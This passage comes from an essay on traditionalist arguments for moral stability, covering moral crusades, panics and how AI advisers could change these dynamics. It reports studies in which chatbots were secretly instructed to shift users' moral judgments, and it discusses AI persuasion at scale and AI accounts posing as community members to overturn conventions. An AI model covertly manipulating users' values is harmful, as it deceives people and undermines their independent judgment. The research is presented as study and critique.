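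Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a change would bring the village a gain of 10 if it succeeds and a loss of 20 if it fails. The village should make the change only if its probability of success is above 0.67. A campaigner bears one hundredth of the gain or loss, and also wins admiration worth 0.1 if the village adopts her proposal. She benefits on average if the probability of success is greater than

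(0.2 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 0.33.

If the admiration is worth more than 0.2 to the campaigner, she benefits even when the change is certain to fail. This supports the traditionalist worry, especially for norms whose effects take a generation to appear, because she may have gained the admiration and moved away by then.

But people also win admiration by defending old norms. An opponent with the same one-hundredth share, and the same reward of 0.1 for blocking the change, gains nothing from letting it through even if it is certain to succeed. Tosi and Warmke do not claim that only one political side grandstands, or that a person who grandstands must be wrong. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended some grandstanding, because many people's willingness to stake their reputations on a view can be evidence for it. Like any pooled judgment, this evidence is weak if they are copying one another.

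Many well-known moral entrepreneurs were conservatives in the ordinary sense. Anthony Comstock persuaded Congress in 1873 to ban obscene material and contraceptives from the post. Mary Whitehouse, a British schoolteacher, began a campaign in 1964 against what she saw as the moral decline of television. Such crusades can produce the rapid, untested change that conservatives warn about when they defend old norms by creating new laws and agencies. Garland notes that panics over drugs and sex offenders led to systems of imprisonment and surveillance that outlasted the alarm.

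The abolitionists were moral entrepreneurs too, and Becker's portrait of the righteous crusader fits some of them well. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison publicly burned a copy of the Constitution because it protected slavery. He also suffered for his cause when a mob dragged him through Boston with a rope around him in 1835. In Britain, several hundred thousand people are said to have given up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s. Their sacrifice was small beside what the enslaved endured, but it shows that they wanted more than praise. A traditionalist who condemns all moral crusades has to condemn these campaigns along with Comstock's, or admit to objecting only to bad ones.

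### Telling a sound campaign from a panic

Some panics have irreversible effects, and waiting to see how a campaign turns out may do too much harm to people suffering under a bad norm. People therefore have to judge a campaign while it is going on. Anger and simple slogans do not help much in distinguishing a panic from a sound campaign, because sound campaigns have both too. Consensus does not help much either, since it is one of the criteria for a panic and also what reformers hope to achieve.

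A more useful sign is how campaigners treat facts that could embarrass them. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered evidence for the British campaign against the slave trade, examined ships' muster rolls to test the claim that the trade trained sailors for the navy, and found that it killed large numbers of them. His opponents could have checked the same records. Cohen describes a contrasting case. After two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger near Liverpool in 1993, the trial judge suggested that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers soon linked the murder to *Child's Play 3*. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos. Months later, a senior police officer revealed that checks on the boys' homes and rental records had found no sign of that film or anything like it.

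The choice of target is another sign. Two months after Bulger's death, white youths in London murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old. His parents and others campaigned for six years over the failure to convict anyone, until a judicial inquiry found institutional racism in the police. Cohen argues that this never became a full moral panic because the police were too powerful to make a suitable enemy, much of the public did not identify with the victim, and there was no consensus that the problem went beyond one case. None of these reasons bears on whether the complaint was true. Success against people who cannot answer back is weak evidence that campaigners are right, and surviving years of hostile questions from a powerful opponent is stronger evidence.

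It also matters whether the people burdened by a norm are speaking for themselves. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his own account of slavery in 1789 and toured Britain with it. In the village, daughters who describe what they lost because of the custom are better witnesses than a stranger who is indignant on their behalf, though they may still be wrong about the remedy. A campaigner has less chance to benefit from a bad idea if she proposes a trial of her reform, says what would count as failure and promises to stop if it fails.

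Long campaigns are somewhat more trustworthy than sudden ones, because critics have had time to reply. British abolitionists worked for twenty years before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. But alarm about drugs has lasted for over a century, with new substances replacing old ones, and Anslinger's shifting figures show how an agency can sustain it.

These signs test a campaign's claims about the world, so they are of limited help when the dispute is about values. They can also give mixed results for a single campaign. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, some British social workers came to believe that satanic cults were abusing children in rituals. Garland calls this panic entirely delusional. The anthropologist Jean La Fontaine examined 84 alleged cases for the government and found no evidence of satanic cults in any of them. But the social workers had started from the true belief,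 resisted by earlier generations, that adults abuse children more often than respectable people like to think. Someone who dismissed the whole subject as a panic would have been right about the cults but left other children in danger.

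## How AI systems alter the conditions these arguments rely on

How far people can trust an inherited norm depends partly on how a society came to hold it. Communities have to change their norms slowly enough to see the results, and differ from one another so that people can compare those results. Many people have to judge for themselves, and anyone who campaigns for a new norm has to do so in public, where others can answer. No society has ever fully met these conditions. AI advice could weaken all of them together, because hundreds of millions of people now talk every week to chatbots run by a few companies.

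Researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI system changes the answers a person gives afterwards. These measurements don't show whether a society's norms have changed.

### Changing minds before the results appear

A reformer who wants to end the youngest daughter's duty normally has to go from house to house. While she is still arguing with the last families, the first to agree are already finding out how their parents manage at night without it. An AI system could put her case to every household on the same evening, and the village might drop the custom before anyone learned what purpose it had served.

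The best evidence that AI could win such an argument comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different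 groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. One conversation therefore causes little lasting change, even when its effect on the day is large.

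People who use a chatbot every week may have many such conversations, and these experiments do not show whether the effects add up. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, and about 83 per cent of the effect survives each month. If each conversation adds the full 12.9 points, the total climbs towards 74 points, which is hardly credible on a 100-point scale. Whoever controlled the AI could then transform public opinion within about a year. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the total never exceeds 12.9 points, and they would have to keep repeating the conversations to maintain it. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but the range is too wide to support a confident prediction.

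A company can also change the advice its model gives to all its users on the same day. Releasing a new model to a few people first will catch faults that show up within weeks, but not harms that take a generation to appear.

### When many people share an adviser

Pooled judgment has little value if people copy one another, and several recent experiments suggest that people readily follow moral advice from AI. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from a philosopher. Participants trusted the philosopher more than the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they followed the advice.

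In a second experiment with 490 people, participants first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated it very poorly, but when it later offered sensible-looking advice about the laptop or a used car, they moved towards that advice about as much as people who had used the helpful version.

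In a third experiment, good reasons made the AI's recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. This makes it less likely that the earlier results show people independently judging each piece of advice on its merits. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough. People who do this reject nonsense but add little judgment of their own.

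Some people also change their moral judgments when an AI argues against them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), researchers asked people about two well-known dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. After a model argued against their answer, 32 per cent reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 37 per cent in the other. The study had no group that heard counterarguments from a human, so it cannot show that AI is more persuasive than a person.

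Villagers have always copied priests and teachers, but these differed from village to village. An AI adviser shared by a large group can make the group less accurate, even if it is right more often than most of the people it advises. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a moral question, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time gives them all the same answer, which some people copy while the rest judge independently.

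| Share of people who copy the model | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 70% |

People who copy the model are more likely to be right individually, but their copying makes the group less likely to be right. Once a fifth of the voters copy it, the rest can no longer outvote its mistakes. This is an extreme case of the shared influence that reduces the effective number of judges.

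The comparison overstates how reliable past communities were, though, because the 99.9 per cent in the top row assumes that people judged more independently than they have in any real community. If the villagers all copied a priest who was right 55 per cent of the time, they would do better to copy the model. Copying the model reduces accuracy most where people used to disagree for their own reasons.

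### Communities that consult the same model

Cultural selection depends on differences between communities, which also let people see how a reform works before adopting it. Suppose each of twelve villages has a 20 per cent chance of trying a custom that would save lives in the next drought. If the villages decide independently, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one will try it. If all twelve take the advice of a single model that has a 20 per cent chance of recommending the custom, the chance is 20 per cent. With three unrelated models, each advising four villages, it is 49 per cent.

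Those figures assume that people do what the model recommends and that different models give independent advice. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first assumption in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed GPT-4o to reason either from moral rules or from consequences, and had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one version or the other. Each group moved towards its model's principles. Two weeks later, without the model, the groups still differed by a fairly large amount, about 0.5 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and 0.7 in how much they relied on consequences. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers rather than adopted a new principle.

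If AI advice influences moral judgments, people who use the same model would tend to shift in the same direction, wherever they live. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes research in which 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI, yet tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to rules. Writing assistants may have a similar influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy.

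An AI could shift every community's moral views in the same direction without making the communities more alike. If it moved every village five points towards leniency, the villages would differ from one another as much as before. They would become more alike only if it moved the strict ones further than the lenient ones, or drew all of them towards one position. None of these studies compared how much moral views varied across communities before and after they began to use AI, so the fear of moral uniformity rests mostly on inference.

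The assumption that models act independently looks doubtful, at least for copies of one model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, preprint of a 2025 article), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Both partners chose a letter from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they did not. Each copy had a record of only its own last five meetings. Every group came to agree on one letter, within about fifteen rounds of pairings across the whole group for three of the four models tested.

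Separate groups settled on some letters more often than others, although all the letters were equally good. When the whole alphabet was available, they always chose A, because single copies already preferred it. Groups could also develop a shared preference that single copies lacked at the start, because small differences in how the copies responded to past successes and failures added up. Testing one copy alone would not have revealed this bias. So if AI assistants one day arrange favours and payments for villagers, a dozen villages using the same model might arrive at the same convention without anyone choosing it, and their agreement would be no evidence that the convention was good.

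AI could also make communities more varied. Villagers who had never heard of the Na could ask a chatbot how people live when couples keep separate households, and decide to try that arrangement. People would then know about more customs, but how many they practised would depend on whether their advisers, human or artificial, encouraged them to take the risk.

### Campaigners who leave no public record

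Mary Whitehouse and the abolitionists made their case in public, so opponents knew whom to answer. If someone designs a chatbot to change people's morals, each user sees only their own conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether people would notice in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

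When the chatbot pressed for more leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it pressed for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and later to 4.7. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the manipulation. That is plausible, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

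Another weakness of the experiment is that the chatbot always argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them, and the comparison acts had middling ratings to begin with, so they would not have shown much drift. The researchers report further analyses that ruled this explanation out, but a larger trial that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's argument would be more convincing.

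Labelling AI advice may not protect people much, since participants in the laptop experiment followed it about as closely when they knew it came from an AI. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues did not know whether they were talking to a person, but the paper cites other research in which labels did not make AI messages less persuasive. Labels could still help critics, who need to know a campaign exists before they can answer it.

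Even a visible AI campaign would be hard to answer. In the policy experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. At five minutes per claim, a critic would take about three hours to check a 14-minute conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

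Across the experimental groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. Users of a persuasive AI could check its claims, as Clarkson's opponents could have checked his, but apparently few would know which ones to doubt.

AI accounts could also pose as members of a community. In Centola's experiment with human players, a committed quarter of a group was enough to overturn a convention. At that share, one campaigner running 25 accounts could overturn a convention in an online forum of 75 people. Ashery and colleagues ran a similar experiment with only AI agents and found that the share needed ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the convention. With one model, a group abandoned its less favoured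 convention without any committed minority. The range is too wide to assume that a quarter is the threshold for AI agents. It is also weak evidence about people, who might care what their neighbours think but not what strangers on a forum think.

If rival campaigns had equally good AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. People would find that decision harder to notice and challenge than a burning of horror videos.

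### Models that prefer doing nothing

AI might slow moral change, though traditionalists mostly fear that it will speed change up. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas, and did so more often than the people. A second study, with 490 people, found the same pattern.

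It also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A daughter who asked such a model whether she should leave home would tend to hear no, as she would if she asked whether she should stay. GPT-4o did not have this second bias. The companies have since replaced all these models, some several times, so the results are a reason to test current models but do not describe them.

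A preference for inaction also differs from a preference for old norms, because many old norms require people to act. If a son asks whether to take his frail father into his home, a model that favours inaction will tend to advise against it, and so against the inherited duty. The bias protects a norm only where following it means carrying on as before.

Lyu and colleagues found a more direct connection with the status quo in a second experiment. In it, 274 Americans answered the moral dilemmas, some with a model's help, and then considered 11 new policies that their local government might introduce. The rule-based model made people rely more on moral rules, and the more they relied on them, the less willing they were to vote for any of the policies. These included legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists, so the effect did not favour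 one political side. The consequence-based model had no such effect.

The researchers randomly assigned people to models but did not control how much each person relied on rules. The last step, from relying on rules to rejecting policies, is therefore less certain than the first. If that last step is real, a company could make its users warier of change without mentioning politics. Users might also get stuck in their past values if their assistants keep reflecting those values back to them, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have modelled mathematically.

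AI advice could therefore push a society in either direction, depending on what the companies build. A conservative has no reason to welcome an AI that freezes norms by accident, because it would preserve harmful norms like footbinding along with good ones like care for parents. It would also stop the small experiments through which people learn which norms to keep.

### Between an answer and a norm

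Conversations with an AI can change a society's norms only if they reach people. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and most stayed for the whole discussion. A villager who opens a chatbot to ask about a rash may close it as soon as it raises the daughters' duty. If one villager in five had a persuasive conversation and kept the 1.9-point shift that remained at the long follow-up, average opinion in the village would move by about 0.4 points out of 100.

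A change in opinion alters a norm only if it also affects how people treat one another, because approval and blame keep norms in force. Someone may tell a researcher that they now consider a neighbour's conduct less immoral, yet still avoid the neighbour. Teng's team asked participants how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot's overall effect on their answers was modest and had disappeared two weeks later. By then, however, participants whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did favour harsher punishment.

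Opinions also have to spread from the people who talked to the AI to those who did not. This could make the effect much larger. If each convert persuaded half a person on average, and each new convert did the same, the total number of converts would eventually double. But the effect could also shrink, because converts may return to their old view when their families still hold it. These experiments all measured individuals, so they cannot show which happens more often.

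Finally, people may turn against the AI. Parents who discovered that a chatbot had been teaching their children to question the family's duties might defend those duties more fiercely, and the village might ban the chatbot. The weak effect of labels suggests that people don't reject an argument just because a machine produced it. But the participants in those studies had no grievance against the company behind the model, as people might after a public scandal.

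Researchers could measure reach, spread and reaction in a single trial by giving AI advisers to some communities and not to others, then following both for years. The trial would need communities that do not already use AI, and there are fewer of these each year.

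## Constraints on AI systems drawn from these arguments

AI companies cannot wait years for the results of such a trial, because people already bring moral questions to their models every day. The companies could adopt five constraints now, drawn from the arguments for moral stability. A model could avoid campaigning on contested moral questions, explain what a norm does before advising anyone to abandon it, and follow widely shared norms even when its own reasoning departs from them. Companies could release changes to a model's moral advice in reversible stages, and could train it to help people reason within their own traditions.

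### What traditionalist critics want from AI

Few conservatives work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values or intentions people want them to have. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a forum post published after the 2024 American election, reports a survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible). Over 98 per cent of respondents did not identify as conservative.

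In August 2025, the forum user Davidmanheim and a co-author, who say they belong to the conservative minority, published *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. They argue that a parent who has to defend every rule separately will lose them one by one, because the child asks for one exception at a time and each exception becomes a precedent. They think societies lose norms in the same way. An AI built to please people and spare them discomfort would speed up the loss, because it would adapt to everyone and nobody would have to compromise. They would prefer an AI that helps communities keep up their norms and manage their disputes but leaves the arguing to people.

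The mechanism is real, and it resembles the way the town gave up visits and financial help for the old in separate steps. But Davidmanheim and his co-author overstate how hard it is to reverse. For example, they say that once smartphones are normal for ten-year-olds, no parent can undo the norm. Many schools have since banned phones, and in December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts.

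A commenter objected that if resolving conflict efficiently destroys what people value, then markets and mediation must be bad too. Davidmanheim answered that conflict isn't good in itself, but that people may lose something when a machine resolves it for them. An AI could work out a fair rota for three children to look after their father, but if they never argued about it, they might not learn what each was giving up. That loss would probably be small compared with leaving the father alone while they argue.

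*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, gives a different reason for caution. It holds that only a human can be a moral agent, so people remain responsible for the decisions they make with an AI's help. This reason would apply even to a perfectly reliable AI adviser, unlike arguments that depend on ignorance or the risk of error.

Joel Leibo and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, reach a related conclusion, though they are not traditionalists. In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, they reject the assumption that reasonable people would all agree about morality if they thought for long enough. According to Tomašev and colleagues, this work recommends that AI accommodate communities with coherent norms of their own rather than push them all towards a single standard.

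### Advising without campaigning

Suppose a woman of 29 asks a chatbot whether she can leave home. In her village the youngest daughter stays unmarried and looks after her parents, and nobody she knows has ever refused. Her father can no longer cook or wash by himself, and her brothers work abroad. She has a job offer in the city. A model without any of the five constraints might tell her that nobody can inherit a duty they never agreed to, and that she should take the job.

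If the model may not campaign, it will help her make her own decision without giving a verdict on the custom. It can ask what she wants, set out what her father would need, and describe how people defend and criticise such customs. The reasons for this constraint are the value of independent judgment and the difficulty of answering a campaign conducted in private conversations.

The companies' own documents already contain a similar constraint. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda. It counts selective emphasis, and even refusing to discuss controversial topics, as possible ways of steering. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, calls for Claude to be as reticent about its political opinions as most professionals who deal with the public. Neither company wants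 its models to stay silent about everything, and OpenAI, for example, expects them to say plainly that slavery is wrong.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as contested. The chatbot's users around the world disagree sharply about the daughters' duty, but nobody in her village disputes it. If the model tells her that thoughtful people disagree, that may unsettle her more than anything else she has heard about the custom. If the model declines to discuss it, she will probably stay at home. The company can forbid its model to push her in either direction, but any response will still affect her.

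A model can also campaign against a custom without any single answer looking like a campaign, if it advises thousands of daughters and nearly always concludes that leaving is best for the particular family. A company could test for this by inventing several hundred families, varying the father's health, the daughter's wishes and the help available, and counting how often the model recommends leaving. A high count wouldn't prove bias, since leaving might be best for most of the families. But the company would learn how its model tends to advise, and could publish the results for critics to respond to.

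### Explaining what the duty does

The second constraint comes from the knowledge argument and Chesterton's fence. Before giving the daughter reasons to leave, the model would tell her how her staying helps the family, such as by keeping somebody in the house at night and letting her brothers work abroad. It would then ask how the family could manage these things without her. This would improve the answer whichever way she decides, because it would give her a list of arrangements to make instead of a question about whether to go.

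An explanation of this kind can also help reformers. If a model had explained footbinding to a Chinese mother in 1890, she would have learned that it protected her daughter's chances of marrying. The pledges against footbinding solved the problem of finding husbands for daughters with unbound feet.

The strongest objection is that a language model can produce a plausible function for any norm. If the daughter reads that the custom "maintains the bond between the generations", she cannot tell whether anybody has evidence for it. The model should therefore mention only losses that somebody could observe, and say which ones are guesses. It should also describe the custom's drawbacks as carefully as its benefits, since explanations that always left out the drawbacks would favor old norms.

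The explanation should be short in a case like hers. Chesterton was addressing a reformer who wanted to remove the fence for everybody, while the daughter only wants to climb over it. If she leaves and things go badly, one family suffers and the rest of the village learns from it. A government that asked a model to draft a law abolishing the custom should get a much longer answer, with more questions. Anthropic's constitution contains no such rule, though it compares Claude to a newcomer who should take care not to casually override what it inherits.

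### When a model's reasoning leads somewhere unusual

Many people now let an AI system act for them as well as advise them. Suppose the daughter's assistant orders her father's medicine, pays his carer, and answers messages from her brothers. It then works out an argument, which seems sound to it, that adults owe their parents nothing. Under the third constraint, it would keep ordering the medicine. It could tell her about the argument if she asked, but it would not act on it.

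The reason is partly statistical. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the norms that nearly everyone shares is mistaken, and that a model examining them rejects 90 per cent of the mistaken ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 norms, it will reject 90 mistaken ones and 495 sound ones, so only about 15 per cent of its rejections will be right. If 30 in 100 were mistaken, which is more plausible for norms that people already dispute, about 89 per cent of its rejections would be right. The constraint therefore suits norms such as not abandoning a helpless person much better than it suits the youngest daughter's duty.

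Scale is another reason for these constraints. If a model used by millions of people acts on an unusual moral conclusion, it does so in every household that meets the same conditions, so there are no similar households left to compare them with.

Anthropic asks Claude to follow a very similar constraint. Under its constitution, Claude should have a strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways, and should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules because rules "fail to anticipate every situation", a passage that Tomašev and colleagues quote. These two preferences are in tension. Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment in applying ordinary morality, but to distrust that judgment when it leads far from ordinary morality.

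The obvious objection is that conventional conduct has sometimes been terrible. In a slave state in 1850, an assistant that followed local convention would have helped to catch a runaway. Refusing to help is a partial answer, and Anthropic allows Claude to do this as a conscientious objector. Refusing to write a letter to the slave-catchers departs much less from expected conduct than secretly sending them the wrong way. Someone who believes the runaway needed active help will find refusal insufficient, and in this case they would be right. The constraint rules out some good acts in order to prevent a larger number of confident mistakes, and that tradeoff looks worse the more unjust the society is.

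It is also unclear whose conventions count. The convention in the village is for the daughter to stay, while in the city it is for her to marry whom she likes. The norms both places share forbid her to leave her father tonight without telling anyone, and forbid anyone to lock her in the house, but they don't settle whether she should take the job.

### Releasing changes in stages

The case for releasing changes in stages rests on the option value of a trial that people can stop. Suppose a company finds that a new version of its model advises more daughters to leave. The company could give it to a small share of users, compare their opinions with those of people using the old version, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of the models it releases, the numbers that determine how they behave, so returning to an older model is at least technically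 possible.

A large company could easily make such a comparison. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, it would need to survey about 3,900 users of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 1.9 points, the shift that remained at the long follow-up to the persuasion experiments. A large company has that many users in a single town. It could also release the new version to some towns before others, which would preserve differences between communities and show whether a change in opinion led to a change in conduct.

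A short trial like this one would miss harms that take a generation to appear, and no company will hold back a model for thirty years. Withdrawing a model also does not undo the advice it has already given.

The idea behind releasing a model in stages can also improve its advice, although staged release itself doesn't change what the model tells any particular user. The model could suggest that the daughter take the job for three months while a brother comes home or a paid carer stays in the house. She would find out how her father managed and whether she liked the city before she gave up anything permanently. The trial works only if the employer agrees and the village would accept her return.

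### Reasoning from the daughter's own tradition

MacIntyre and Walzer thought people are more likely to listen to criticism that starts from standards they already hold. A model that acted on this view would ask the daughter what she believes about the duty and look for arguments that people in her tradition would recognise. The villagers say that good parents want all their children settled, so she could ask her father whether he wants that for her. A Confucian might remind her that a parent needs reverence as well as food, and that a resentful daughter living with her father may show him less reverence than a contented one who visits.

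Helping people reason within their own tradition differs from giving everybody a balanced survey of opinion. Tomašev and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralism proposed for AI. A model with "Overton pluralism" presents a range of reasonable answers, one with "steerable pluralism" lets users have it reflect a particular perspective, and one with "distributional pluralism" gives answers that match the spread of opinion in some population. A ban on campaigning fits Overton pluralism, while helping people reason within their own tradition needs steerable pluralism. In its constitution, Anthropic leans towards both, since it asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

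Companies would have to work at this, because models already lean towards some people's views. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that training models on human ratings moved their answers towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and made them less representative of older and religious people. A later study with 15,000 people in five countries found that human preferences varied much more than the answers of the models it tested.

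A model risks deciding for a user what her tradition is. A user who mentions her village may do so only to explain her situation, and she may have asked a chatbot rather than an elder because she wanted an outsider's view. If the model answers as the elders would, she doesn't get that view. It should offer arguments from within the tradition, including those of its dissenters, and tell her what outside critics think if she wants to know. Some traditions also conflict with norms that most people share. If a landlord asks for help reasoning about caste by the standards of his own caste, the model should not argue as if no other standards existed.

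### An assistant anchored to the past

A model that remembers its users may also help them reason from values they are starting to outgrow. Tomašev and colleagues study this danger mathematically. They represent a person's values as a point in a space and assume that there is one best point for given circumstances, which moves as circumstances change. The person learns from experience and follows the best point. Meanwhile, the assistant keeps a gradually updated estimate of the person's values and pulls the person back towards that estimate.

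Let *v* be the distance the best position moves in each step of time. Let *w* be the share of the remaining distance to it that a person covers in one step by learning, *a* the strength of the assistant's pull, and *u* the speed at which the assistant updates its picture. If *v* stays constant, everything eventually moves at the same speed, so the assistant's picture trails behind the person's values by *v*/*u*. The assistant then pulls the person back by *a* × *v*/*u* in each step. To keep moving at speed *v*, the person has to learn enough to make up for that pull as well, and this happens only when their distance from the best position is

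*v* × (1 + *a*/*u*) / *w*.

The table gives some results for *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1.

| Strength of pull (*a*) | Speed of updating (*u*) | Distance from the best position | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | – | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 110 |

If a step is a month, a person without an assistant holds values suited to the circumstances of ten months ago, while a person with a powerful assistant that updates slowly holds values suited to those of nine years ago. After a single sudden change, a person takes about 7 steps to move halfway to the new best position without an assistant and about 69 with this one. Talking to friends does not help on average if everyone faces the same change, because the friends are just as far behind.

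The person may not notice, because in the worst row the assistant's picture differs from their own values by only 0.2. Under the simulations' default settings, they would still use the assistant about 82 per cent of the time. If flattery removed nine-tenths of that mismatch's effect on their trust, the figure would rise to 98 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the person and the assistant agree while both fall behind.

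These results depend heavily on the strength of the pull. At an *a* of 0.5, a person moves halfway towards the assistant's picture in every step, far more than the persuasion experiments suggest for lasting effects. With the weaker pull of 0.05 and quick updating, the assistant has little effect. The model is mainly useful for showing that a strong pull does much more harm when the assistant's picture of its user is out of date.

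A traditionalist will object more fundamentally to the assumption that there is a best set of values to track and that circumstances always move it in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as a loss of protection for human rights, and that an anchor to past values might protect people from the harmful ones. In one extension, institutions gradually adapt to the values people hold, so people whose values change slowly also slow the change in their surroundings. The researchers call this "double stagnation". If the change were harmful, a conservative could describe the same result as moral stability.

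Still, the anchor in this model is a poor substitute for tradition, because it holds people to their own past opinions, which nobody has tested over generations. If the daughter rejected the village's values in her twenties and is now returning to them, an assistant anchored to her opinions at 22 will hold her back.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant reduce its pull and update faster whenever the person falls behind. Faster updating also stops the assistant from drawing people back to their old position once they have adapted. But to apply this rule directly, the assistant would already have to know the best position. A company that claimed to know which values its users should move towards would have to answer nearly every argument for caution about moral change. It would be safer for the assistant to treat its memories as possibly out of date and ask. In the daughter's case,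 it could say that she used to think the duty unfair and ask whether she still does.

### Norms that economic change may remove anyway

One commenter on *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment* thought the discussion missed the main danger. If advanced AI transforms the economy, communities that keep their old norms will lose resources to those that drop them, so the norms will disappear regardless of what AI assistants say about them. Another commenter added that people tolerate disagreement largely because they depend on one another, and that AI may end that dependence.

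Davidmanheim largely accepted the prediction. He replied that AI on its present course would preserve no values, conservative or otherwise, and that he and his co-author were asking what future people should want before asking how to achieve it. That is a fair reply to a charge of naivety, but it does not refute the prediction.

The prediction is plausible for some norms. If a machine can lift, wash and watch over an old man for less than his daughter would earn in a week, few families will keep a daughter at home to do it. But whether his children still visit him, and whether the neighbours think badly of them if they don't, depends less on the price of care than on what people say to one another and, increasingly, what their AI assistants say to them. The constraints could therefore matter most for the parts of a norm that cost little to keep.

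Competition between companies is a more immediate problem. A daughter who wants permission to leave can try another chatbot if the first one asks her who will be with her father at night. If users prefer models that agree with them, a company that is alone in adopting these constraints may lose users and have little influence on norms. Competition most threatens the constraint that a model explain a norm's functions, because explanations make answers longer and less welcome. It probably least threatens the constraint that a model behave conventionally, since most people would rather not have an assistant that acts on its own moral theories.

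### Who chooses

Somebody has to decide which questions are contested, which norms are widely shared and what belongs to a tradition. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis feared that a few people, whom he called "conditioners", would one day have the power to decide the values of everyone after them. Earlier teachers also shaped the young, but they passed on a morality that they believed bound them too. Lewis compared these teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

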